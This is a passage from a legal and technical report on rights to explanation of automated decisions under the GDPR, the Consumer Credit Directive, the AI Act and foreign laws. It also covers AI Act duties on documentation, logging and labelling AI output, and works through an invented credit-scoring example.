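Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access where it would endanger a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a general exclusion. A controller that believes the answer would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must hand the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, presents the judgment as somewhat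 reassuring for companies, since answering a request does not necessarily require full disclosure of a secret.

Even a short explanation can reveal part of a formula, though. If the bank tells the applicant that she would just have reached the cut-off with 6,000 euros more income, or with three more years at her address, she can work out that the formula treats a year at an address as worth 2,000 euros of income. A competitor who collected enough of these explanations could reconstruct most of the weights. The software company might object that this leaks its formula, but an authority that accepted the objection would be rejecting a kind of explanation the CJEU has recommended.

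CK's case also shows that an explanation can be false, and a person who receives only a concise one has little chance of noticing. The main protection is access for the authority or court, which depends on somebody bringing a complaint. Less than two weeks after the judgment, and without waiting for a complaint, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services about the right to information in credit scoring.

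### The Uber decision

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber for its conduct towards drivers between 2018 and 2022, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions under the GDPR. The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers and moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority that worked on the case, the Dutch authority's decision on Uber covers two practices. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority classed both practices as automated individual decisions because no human intervened. The deactivations affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account can't accept rides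 or earn money through the platform.

The authority therefore found a breach of article 22, so it must have concluded that none of the exceptions made the deactivations lawful. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists the legal basis for this second finding as article 13, which concerns what a company tells people when it collects their data. The fine is thus a strong precedent on human involvement and notices, but a weaker one on what a driver may demand after a deactivation.

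The decision is not final, because Uber has appealed. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes a spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said that the company's policies include human reviews. It may matter a good deal whether a review came before the deactivation or only after a driver complained, because a later review doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one. A later review is a safeguard for automated decisions that an exception allows.

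Drivers have also enforced their rights themselves. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay drivers from Britain and Portugal 584,000 euros for not being transparent about their automated dismissal, plus 4,000 euros for each further day it failed to comply. A daily penalty is probably more useful than a fine to someone who just wants an answer.

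In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are permitted. PPC Land notes that a company could then fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Meanwhile, the Dutch authority is working on guidance under the current text, and in April 2026 it consulted on a draft about the right to explanation, including the difference between general and specific explanations. Shortly before the consultation, it found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for a human to intervene.

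### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers in the EU have had a second route to an explanation. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer signs every letter. Górski considers this a much lower threshold than the GDPR's and a clear improvement.

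The consumer can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. This includes the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance for the decision and its effects on it. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above 100,000 euros. Each member state has to write the directive into national law, so the consumer would rely on her own country's version against the lender.

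The duty falls on the lender even when a credit agency calculates the score. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU assumed that a lender generally does not know how the agency's score is calculated. Such a bank now has to get enough information from the agency to answer its customers, presumably through its contract with the agency. The bank in the invented case is better placed because it can at least run the formula it bought.

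The required content of the explanation is less certain. Górski lists readings that range from a bare statement that the lender used an AI system to a full mathematical description of how the model turned inputs into an output. The directive's wording is close to the GDPR's, so the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which excludes both extremes, is a natural guide. However, the GDPR's phrase has no counterpart to the directive's word "risks". A lender could reasonably take it to include the chance of an error, such as counting a disputed bill as a missed payment, but the directive is too recent for any court to have confirmed this.

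### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, which lawmakers added late in the drafting, is the only right to an explanation in EU law written specifically for AI systems. It covers a person subject to a decision that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Those systems include ones for credit scoring and recruitment, but Article 86 excludes the ones for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

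The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. This duty applies even if the decision was not fully automated. The applicant would learn from an explanation of the system's role whether the score settles the matter or a loan officer can overrule it. She could not learn this from information about the formula, however detailed. The cut-off of 50 would presumably be a main element of her refusal, even though it is not part of the model.

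Article 86 has a gap where a credit agency and a lender are separate. It concerns decisions that the deployer takes, but under the Commission's draft guidelines the agency is the deployer, while the lender, which takes the decision, is only a third party. The CJEU closed much the same gap in the GDPR in the SCHUFA case by treating the credit score as the decision. It could do the same for article 86, but until it does, an agency has an argument for refusing to explain the decision.

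### Whether article 86 covers credit at all

Under Article 86(3) of the AI Act, the right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that this right does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to an explanation. Mahale, however, treats credit decisions as covered by Article 86.

The wording offers some support to each side. Article 86 applies "only to the extent that" the right is not provided elsewhere, which suggests comparing the content of the rights, not just asking whether another law deals with credit. The directive requires an explanation of the creditworthiness assessment and of its effects on the decision. If a bank refused the applicant partly because it had stopped lending to people in her profession, that policy might fall outside the assessment but still be a main element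 of the decision, in which case Article 86 would add to what the directive requires. Article 86 would also matter for borrowers the directive does not cover, such as a person seeking a mortgage.

In an ordinary case, the two explanations overlap so much that a separate right would mostly produce a second letter with the same content. Lawmakers presumably made the right subsidiary to avoid this. Górski's conclusion therefore seems sound for a consumer loan like the invented one, but it seems too broad for all credit scoring.

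After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the same clause may limit article 86 more broadly. If article 15 of the GDPR gives a genuine right to an explanation of every automated decision, article 86 may add little for fully automated decisions in any field, including recruitment. It would mainly cover decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system, along with any information about the system's role that the GDPR does not require.

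### The United States, South Korea and the United Kingdom

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant, generally within 30 days. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. This duty applies whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. A lender cannot merely state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal consumer finance regulator, added that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse.

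The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare each of the applicant's factors with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the minimum, or with the average of all applicants, and it accepts other methods. In the credit example, the bank could therefore lawfully send the applicant a notice that lists missed payments and years at her address, or one that lists missed payments and income, depending on the comparison it chose. The commentary also does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The bank could write "length of residence" without telling her that three more years would have been enough.

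South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with an initial grace period for fines. It covers "high-impact" AI, including AI used for loan screening. Companies that develop such AI, or offer products or services that use it, must have a plan for explaining, as far as is technically feasible, its results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. Including training data goes beyond the European rights, which focus on the affected person's own data, but a duty to have a plan is weaker than an individual's right to an answer. South Korea's data protection law is a closer counterpart to the GDPR. Since March 2024, it has let people refuse certain fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation of them.

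The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Companies may now make significant automated decisions much more freely, but strict limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must give the person affected information about the decision and let that person respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply if someone approves it without properly considering it. The right of access in article 15 still applies. British courts may take account of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but do not have to follow it.

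| Law | Trigger | Who must explain | Content | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, articles 13–15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Controller, which may be a credit agency | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data; significance and consequences | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case |
| Consumer Credit Directive, article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | Lender | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | No mortgages; few loans above 100,000 euros |
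| AI Act, article 86 | Deployer's decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with significant effects | Deployer | Role of the system; main elements of the decision | Critical infrastructure; exceptions in other laws; other EU explanation rights |
| US Regulation B | Refusal of credit or similar adverse action, however decided | Lender | Specific principal reasons | No need to explain how or why a factor counted |
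| Korean AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, including loan screening | Companies that develop the AI or offer services with it | Plan to explain results, main criteria and training data in outline | Technical feasibility |
| UK GDPR, articles 15 and 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Controller | Information about the decision; logic involved | Exemptions in UK data protection law |

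### Which explanation methods fit which duty

None of these laws prescribes a technical method, and the differences in content favour different ones.

A ranked list of feature attributions suits an American notice, which has to give the principal reasons and little else. A counterfactual would suit it badly, because it would show the applicant that an income of 44,000 euros would have been enough, but not that her missed payments did the most to lower her score relative to other people's.

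The CJEU has endorsed counterfactual information under the GDPR, but a single counterfactual would not meet the court's standard, because the person must understand which of their data the controller used. A letter that mentions only income leaves out the missed payments and the years at the address. The bank could list all three inputs with their values, state which way each one moves the score, and add one or two changes that would have led to approval. Shapley shares would be a weaker choice for this letter, because the bank would have to explain the comparison group before the person could understand the number −4. Górski also cites studies in which people shown the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP were unsure what to make of it.

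Explanations based on approximations may not satisfy the words "actually applied". If LIME's copy of the model is poor near the applicant's case, the bank would be explaining principles it did not apply. A language model's written reasoning has a similar weakness because it may omit what drove the decision. A bank that relies on either would need evidence that its explanations are faithful for the kind of decision in question, which favours readable models.

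Article 86 requires information that no explanation algorithm produces. Sovrano and colleagues ranked SHAP first among ten methods for Article 86, but SHAP works on a model's inputs and outputs and cannot show whether a loan officer may depart from the score, so someone at the bank has to describe the procedure. The same applies to the "risks" in the Consumer Credit Directive. Górski argues that borrowers need a justification of the decision more than a technical explanation of it.

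The CJEU recognised the right so that people could contest decisions, and the part of the letter that lists the bank's inputs may be the most valuable for doing so. Freiesleben and colleagues found that counterfactuals and LIME cannot establish that a particular refusal was wrong, whereas an error in the inputs can. One of the applicant's two missed payments was the phone bill she had disputed. She can object the same day if the bank names the bills, but if it writes only "two missed payments", she may assume that it knows something she has forgotten. Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles her to a copy of her personal data and any available information about the source of data that did not come from her, so she should ask for these together with the explanation.

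## Legal duties to document and log high-risk AI systems

A bank that has to explain a credit refusal can pass on only what it knows about its scoring formula, and the software company knows far more. The AI Act addresses this by requiring a chain of records, most of which the provider has to create. The law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current articles. None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for credit scoring, recruitment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

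### Technical documentation

Under Article 11, the provider must write the technical documentation before it sells the system and keep it up to date. It must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and Annex IV lists its minimum contents. The main items would look like this for the credit formula.

| Annex IV item | Credit example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| General logic, key design choices with their reasons and assumptions, what the system optimises for, relevance of its parameters | The formula, and why the company chose a weighted sum of these three inputs | Explanation and tracing |
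| How the software components feed into one another | A program counts missed payments and passes the number to the formula | Explanation and tracing |
| Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data | Which old loans the company used, and that it left out disputed bills | Tracing |
| Test methods and results, with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | The formula's accuracy, and who vouched for it | Tracing |
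| Version, relation to earlier versions, relevant changes | Release 7 and its new way of counting bills | Tracing |
| Expected accuracy, including for particular groups, and aids for interpreting outputs | How reliable a score of 44 is | Explanation |

Annex IV goes further than several of the ethics guidelines because it covers the reasons for design choices as well as the choices themselves. But those reasons are the provider's, so the file would normally not include the cut-off of 50, which the bank chose.

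The word "relevant" also leaves room for error. The programmer who changed how release 7 reads bills may have considered the fix too minor to record in the file. The documentation would then describe a program the bank no longer used, and its readers would have no reason to suspect this.

The technical documentation required by Article 11 is intended for national authorities and notified bodies, independent organisations that certify products. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. Providers of other systems, such as a credit formula, assess themselves before sale by checking their own quality management, examining their own documentation and confirming that they developed the system as the documentation describes. The first outsider to read the documentation may therefore be an official who is already investigating a problem. Article 11 gives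 neither the bank using the formula nor the person applying for credit a right to see it.

### Automatic logs

The technical documentation describes the system in general, so individual applicants' cases can appear only in the event log. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, so that their functioning can be traced to a degree that suits their purpose.

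The system must be able to record events relevant to three tasks: identifying when the system becomes a risk or changes substantially, helping the provider monitor products it has sold, and helping the deployer monitor the system in use. These tasks do not include answering a complaint from one person.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out wanted people in a crowd, and not for uses such as credit scoring or recruitment. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. The list does not include the software version or how close a match had to be.

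The software company could therefore read its duty narrowly. Suppose the log held only the daily number of applications, the approval rate and the average count of missed payments. The average would probably have jumped on the day the bank installed release 7, so the log would have served all three monitoring tasks without containing any entry about the applicant.

On a broader reading, a scoring system's functioning is traceable only if the log shows which inputs led to which score. This reading seems better for credit, where an error harms one person at a time and may never show up in an average, but the article does not settle the matter.

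Some vagueness about what to log is reasonable. Entries that suit a credit formula would be of little use for software that analyses chest scans. A full log also creates another copy of people's financial details, and data protection law requires companies to store no more personal data than they need. But a short general minimum, such as the time, the system version and a reference to the inputs, would have suited almost any system used to make decisions about people.

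The wording leaves another gap, because a system can "allow for" logging even if nobody has switched it on. Article 26 partly closes this gap by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so the bank must leave logging on if the instructions require it.

### The draft logging standard

A harmonised standard could supply the missing detail on logging. The European Commission's 2025 request to the European standards bodies refers back to Article 12, so the standard's drafters have to work out much of the content.

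Their text, prEN 18229-1, went to enquiry in May 2026, according to the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). National standards bodies comment on a draft at this stage. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft's contents as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so a lender probably won't find a list of entries for credit decisions in it.

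A companion international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. It defines common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, 2025). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, but that neither standard was finished. The iTeh entry lists the European edition's publication date as 14 June 2027, less than six months before the logging duty begins.

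Providers can rely on a published standard to show that they comply with the AI Act only after the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission first did this in October 2026, for a standard on quality management. Providers therefore could not rely on the draft logging standard in this way at that point.

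The drafters once planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single part, according to an entry by the Serbian standards institute, ISS, but have since separated them. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as Part 2, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists human oversight as Part 3, with a German enquiry that ran until 7 October 2026. Separate texts are probably easier to finish, but one could specify what a log contains and another what an explanation needs, without anyone checking that the log contains enough for the explanation.

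Outsiders have trouble following this work. DIN, the German standards body, charges at least 105.20 euros for the draft of Part 3. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open. Her request matters particularly for logging because the standard may largely determine what Article 12 means in practice.

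### What the log of an AI agent would need

A weighted sum needs few log entries, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps to reach a decision. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) examines what a provider would have to record for someone to establish later which step caused the outcome.

Mahale's test case is an artificial chain with an opening step, a lookup, a filler step and a final action. Each produces a 0 or a 1. The final action repeats the lookup's result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the lookup and the final action, so the opening and filler steps don't affect it.

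Suppose the lookup and the final action both produced 1, which makes the outcome 1. An investigator measures the lookup's influence by rerunning the chain from that point many times with new random draws. The average outcome is 0.5, so the lookup seems to have made a difference of 0.5. But rerunning the chain from the opening step also gives an average of 0.5, because the lookup then gets a new draw too, so the opening step, which does nothing, appears as important as the lookup.

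The investigator can tell them apart by redoing one step and reusing the original random draws for every later step. Redoing the opening step then changes nothing, while redoing the lookup still brings the average down to 0.5. This works only if the log contains the random draws or a way to recreate them.

Even with those draws, a result of zero can be misleading. In about one run in ten, the final action reverses the lookup, so the outcome is always the average of a 0 and a 1. Redoing the lookup then changes nothing, even though the lookup contributes directly to the outcome. An investigator needs the recorded draws to recognise these runs.

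Article 12 mentions nothing of this kind. Mahale had no live system to test, so the results do not show how often such confusion would arise with real agents. They do show that a log can list every step in the right order without being enough to identify the one that mattered.

### Instructions for the deployer

The bank learns about the system mainly from information the provider must give it under Article 13. The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use. These cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, known risks, human oversight measures, any features that help to explain an output, and how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

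This document supports both explanation and tracing, and the bank needs both to answer the applicant. To tell her why she scored 44, its staff have to know how the formula treats her three figures. To check whether the figure of two missed payments is correct, they have to know what the program counts as a missed payment and where the log shows the bills it counted. A line stating that disputed bills do not count would have let an employee spot the error in release 7.

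Article 13 requires specifications for input data only "when appropriate", information on explaining outputs only "where applicable", and information on logs only "where relevant". A company selling a black box might argue that its product has no features for explaining outputs, so there is nothing to describe. The general duty to make outputs interpretable has no such exception, but its standard, "sufficiently transparent", leaves much to the provider's judgement.

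The article also does not expressly entitle the bank to the formula. The company could deliver a program that returns a score of 44, along with a note that scores below 50 indicate a high risk of default. The bank could work out the weights of such a short sum by trying different inputs, but with a neural network it would have to rely on methods such as SHAP or LIME.

Trying different inputs would not reveal why a missed payment lowers the score by ten points. The reason is in the technical documentation, which the bank has no right to see. The Act therefore doesn't guarantee the bank all the information it needs to meet its duties to the applicant under Article 86 and the other laws on explanations. A careful bank would ask for more information in its contract with the company.

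The bank must also write a document of its own, because Article 27 requires deployers of credit-scoring systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system. The assessment draws on the provider's instructions and describes the bank's process, the people likely to be affected, the risks to them, and the arrangements for oversight and complaints. The bank must then notify the authority of the results. The bank could include the cut-off of 50 in the description of its process, but Article 27 does not require the bank to justify it.

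### How long the records last

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation and its quality-management records for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer for logs under its control, such as the bank's event log.

The difference is understandable because technical documentation is one file with little personal data, whereas logs grow with every application and may contain the finances of thousands of people. However, an authority that began investigating in the third year might find a full account of how the company built the formula but no record of anyone it had scored.

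Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. For credit scoring, that arguably means as long as a refused applicant can still go to court. Data protection law may require earlier deletion, which Articles 19 and 26 allow. Banks must also keep their logs as part of the records required by financial services law, which may mean a longer period. Article 26 has no equivalent rule for an ordinary employer that uses AI to select job applicants.

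The ten-year retention period also has a weakness, because it starts when the system goes on the market rather than when it is last used. If the bank were still using an unchanged version to refuse people in the eleventh year, the company could already have destroyed the system's documentation.

### What authorities can see

An authority can use a reasoned request under Article 21 to demand the documentation a provider needs to prove compliance and any logs the provider controls. It can also obtain the bank's logs, because Article 74 extends the EU's general market surveillance powers to deployers and Article 26 obliges deployers to cooperate.

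Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as its tasks require. The authority can access source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has already tried tests and audits based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

In the credit example, the mistake is in the source code of the program that counts bills. The authority would have to start with a test, such as entering a disputed bill to see whether the program counts it. That would reveal the error without access to the code, so requiring tests first seems a fair compromise between investigating errors and protecting trade secrets. It would work less well for an error that appears only with an unusual combination of inputs, which a tester might not think to try.

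The financial supervisor is normally the authority responsible for AI that banks use in their financial services. Supervisors know credit models well, but much of their work concerns whether a bank is sound rather than whether it treated one customer correctly. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

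When a system is built on another company's general-purpose model, such as a large language model, a national authority may be unable to get the information it needs about that model. It can then turn to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

When the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office usually supervises the system, except in areas such as finance and critical infrastructure. The Office can then order the company to explain the system and retain data. An order issued in time could preserve logs that the company would otherwise delete after six months.

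These articles do not entitle the applicant to see the documentation, the instructions or the log, though she can complain to the authority. She depends on the explanation the bank gives her and on her right under the GDPR to a copy of her own data.

### What compliance would involve in recruitment

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) apply the duties to a recruitment system that relies on another company's language model at several stages and is much harder to document than a credit formula. They chose it to test the law on a hard case. University researchers worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a list of questions for providers.

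The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers and compares the lists to score each candidate. It then ranks the candidates for a shortlist, and a human recruiter makes the final decision.

The comparison often uses cosine similarity, which measures how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Suppose a job requires Python, SQL and German, written as (1, 1, 1), and a candidate's CV mentions only Python and SQL, written as (1, 1, 0). The similarity is

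(1×1 + 1×1 + 1×0) / (√3 × √2) = 2 / 2.45 = 0.82

In a keyword system, each number stands for a word, so a recruiter can see that the missing German lowered the score. Newer systems use lists of numbers that a neural network has learned. These lists capture meaning much better, but no single number in them stands for a skill. The log could contain the same 0.82 for either system, but only in the keyword system would that entry, together with the two lists, also explain the score.

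Each record in the chain becomes harder to produce when a provider builds its system on another company's language model. In the technical documentation, the provider has to describe the model and how it built the model into its product. It can describe the integration, but it may know little about the model's training data or how the other company tested the model.

The log would have to cover every stage to be useful. If the software misread the dates on a CV and dropped two years of experience, a log of only the final ranking would not help anyone find the mistake. An investigator would need the CV, the information the software extracted from it, the job description, the score and the version of the language model.

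The instructions would also have to include an explanation of what a score means, because a recruiter might mistake 0.82 for an 82% chance that the candidate is suitable.

The company that provides the recruitment system is legally responsible, even where the maker of the language model has the relevant information. Punzi and colleagues warn that such gaps can prevent the provider from gathering evidence that it complies. The employer may then struggle to oversee the system, and the candidates bear the consequences.

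The 2026 amendments address part of this problem. Article 25 now expressly requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies it with an AI model. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and both sides can be fined for neglecting this duty. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, except those supplying general-purpose models.

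A small recruitment firm may still have little bargaining power against a large AI developer. Access to the model would only partly help, since even a model with published parameters is hard to interpret. The list of questions is also unproven, because Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation to future work.

### Why lawmakers postponed the duties

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

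The European Parliament and Council of the European Union gave two main reasons for the postponement. Standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late, and keeping the original date would have raised costs more than lawmakers considered justified. Mahale takes this as an official acknowledgement that the means of demonstrating compliance were not ready, and points out that the right to an explanation in Article 86 was not postponed, although the records that could support it were.

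A provider may comply without a standard, so the argument about standards is weaker than it looks. Article 12 would have been vague in August 2026, but a company could still have logged its inputs, outputs and versions. A stronger argument is that a company that built its own logging system might have had to rebuild it once the standard came out. The absence of authorities is also a serious problem, since nobody would have checked the records.

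The EU's data protection authorities accepted some of these difficulties in a joint opinion of January 2026. But they were concerned about the effect on fundamental rights, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, including transparency.

Lawmakers also let more companies provide the technical documentation in a simplified form. The option, already open to small and medium-sized companies, now extends to "small mid-caps", which have outgrown that category but employ fewer than 750 people. Lawmakers reasoned that these companies face similar administrative burdens and should not suddenly become subject to the full rules as they grow.

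One objection is that a system's risk does not depend on the size of its maker. A company with twenty employees could sell a credit formula to every bank in a country. The form still has to cover the elements of Annex IV, so its effect will depend on how much detail the European Commission lets companies leave out.

A transitional rule may have a longer-lasting effect than the delay. Systems already on the market when the duties begin fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. Lawmakers clarified that one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same model. If the software company sold its formula to a single bank in November 2027, it could still sell it to others in 2030 without technical documentation or logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

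The rule existed before the amendments, but the new date gives providers of credit and recruitment systems sixteen more months to use it. They also have a reason to avoid major changes afterwards, even improvements, because a significant redesign would bring the whole system under the duties.

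## Legal duties to label AI output and publish information about models

Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but two other groups of transparency duties in the AI Act already apply. Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or viewing content it generated. Article 53, which took effect a year earlier, requires developers of general-purpose models to provide information about them. Neither article would help the applicant find out why the bank refused her, and neither produces a full history of a system.

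### Telling people that AI is involved

Under Article 50(1), the provider of a system that interacts directly with people must make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's guidelines interpret "obvious" narrowly, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A coding assistant for professional programmers may qualify, but general awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. A notice buried in the terms and conditions does not meet the duty to inform. AI agents must also disclose the person they are acting for. Under Article 50(3), a shop that uses cameras to guess customers' moods must tell them so by the time the cameras first detect them.

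The Commission approved the content of the guidelines late, thirteen days before the duties began. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The duties did not depend on that adoption.

The applicant gains little from Article 50. The scoring formula doesn't interact with her, so Article 50(1) does not cover it. Article 50(1) would cover a chatbot that took her application, but she could know that the chatbot was an AI without knowing that a formula had decided her case. From December 2027, Article 26 will require the bank to tell her that it is using a high-risk system on her. Until then, she depends on the GDPR's notice about automated decisions.

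### How a machine-readable mark works

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. A provider whose system reached the market before the duty took effect on 2 August 2026 has a grace period that ends on 2 December 2026. The law firm Goodwin writes in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* that deployers must mark output too, but the Act places this duty only on providers.

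The technical details are in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drew up and the Commission published in June 2026. It recommends at least two methods of marking AI output in most cases, because no single technique meets the Act's standard. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes the two main methods, metadata and watermarks.

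Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content. In a typical scheme, the generator calculates a hash of an image, adds the time and a statement that AI produced the image, and signs all three with a private key that only the AI company holds. Anyone can use the company's public key to check the signature and detect later changes to the image, but a screenshot of the image does not contain the metadata.

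A watermark is a pattern in the content itself that people cannot perceive. For text, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before the model generates each token, a secret key determines which half of the vocabulary is favoured, and the model is made more likely to choose from that half. Text written without the key has about 50% favoured tokens. If the watermark raises this to 75%, a text of 200 tokens contains 150 favoured ones, and chance alone would produce at least that many in fewer than one in a trillion texts. In a text of 20 tokens, the same share is 15 favoured ones, which chance would produce in about one in 50 texts, so a detector that relied on such short texts would wrongly flag many written by people.

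This helps explain why the code exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking. The Commission's guidelines also exclude source code and very short outputs, such as single words and data labels. The applicant's score of 44 would presumably need no mark, but if the bank had a language model write her refusal letter, a long enough letter would need one.

### What the mark traces

Suppose someone circulates a fake recording in which the bank's director announces that the bank is insolvent. A journalist could use the mark to establish that AI produced the recording and probably which company's generator it came from, since the signature or the detector belongs to that company. A provenance graph would show this as a single arrow from the recording to the generator.

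The code requires the mark to record that AI generated the content, with a signature and a time. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code recommends including other metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data, so the mark would not name the person who ordered the recording. The mark also need not show which voices the company used to train the generator, which version was running or who approved its release. An investigator could use the company's name and the time in the mark to ask the company for its records of these details, but would depend on what the company had kept. The code lists logging of outputs as optional, and such a log might connect the recording to the request that produced it.

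A missing mark is weak evidence that content was not generated by AI, because someone may have removed the mark or the content may predate the duty. The code does not require forensic detection, which means trying to recognise unmarked AI content, because the available tools are not yet good enough.

Signatories must offer a detector, in principle free of charge. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that a journalist does not have to try each company's detector separately. Google already shares its watermarking technology, SynthID, with companies including OpenAI and NVIDIA, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

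### Labels for viewers and readers

People cannot see a machine-readable mark, so Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people when content is a deepfake. A deepfake is audio, video or imagery that AI has generated or altered, that resembles real people, places or events, and that would falsely appear authentic. Under the guidelines, it does not matter whether the maker intended to deceive, so a film with an actor digitally made to look younger can count. For artistic works, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

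Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. This includes financial news, but not product descriptions or a chatbot's reply that only one user sees. They do not need the label if a competent person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Paul, Weiss notes that spell-checking does not count as review and that, under the code, publishers need documented workflows to rely on this exception.

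By 18 November 2026, the code had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the provider section, but not Midjourney or xAI. Those two companies must still mark their output, and they must show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

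An authority could still find that a company that signed and followed the code had broken Article 50. The European Commission says that signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but lawmakers stated in the Digital Omnibus that such codes have limited legal effect and, unlike harmonised standards, give no presumption of conformity. The fine could reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authority would need good reasons for its finding, however, since the Commission has judged the code adequate.

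### Article 53 and general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks, and other companies build products on it. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the model's developer to prepare separate information for authorities, for those companies and for the public.

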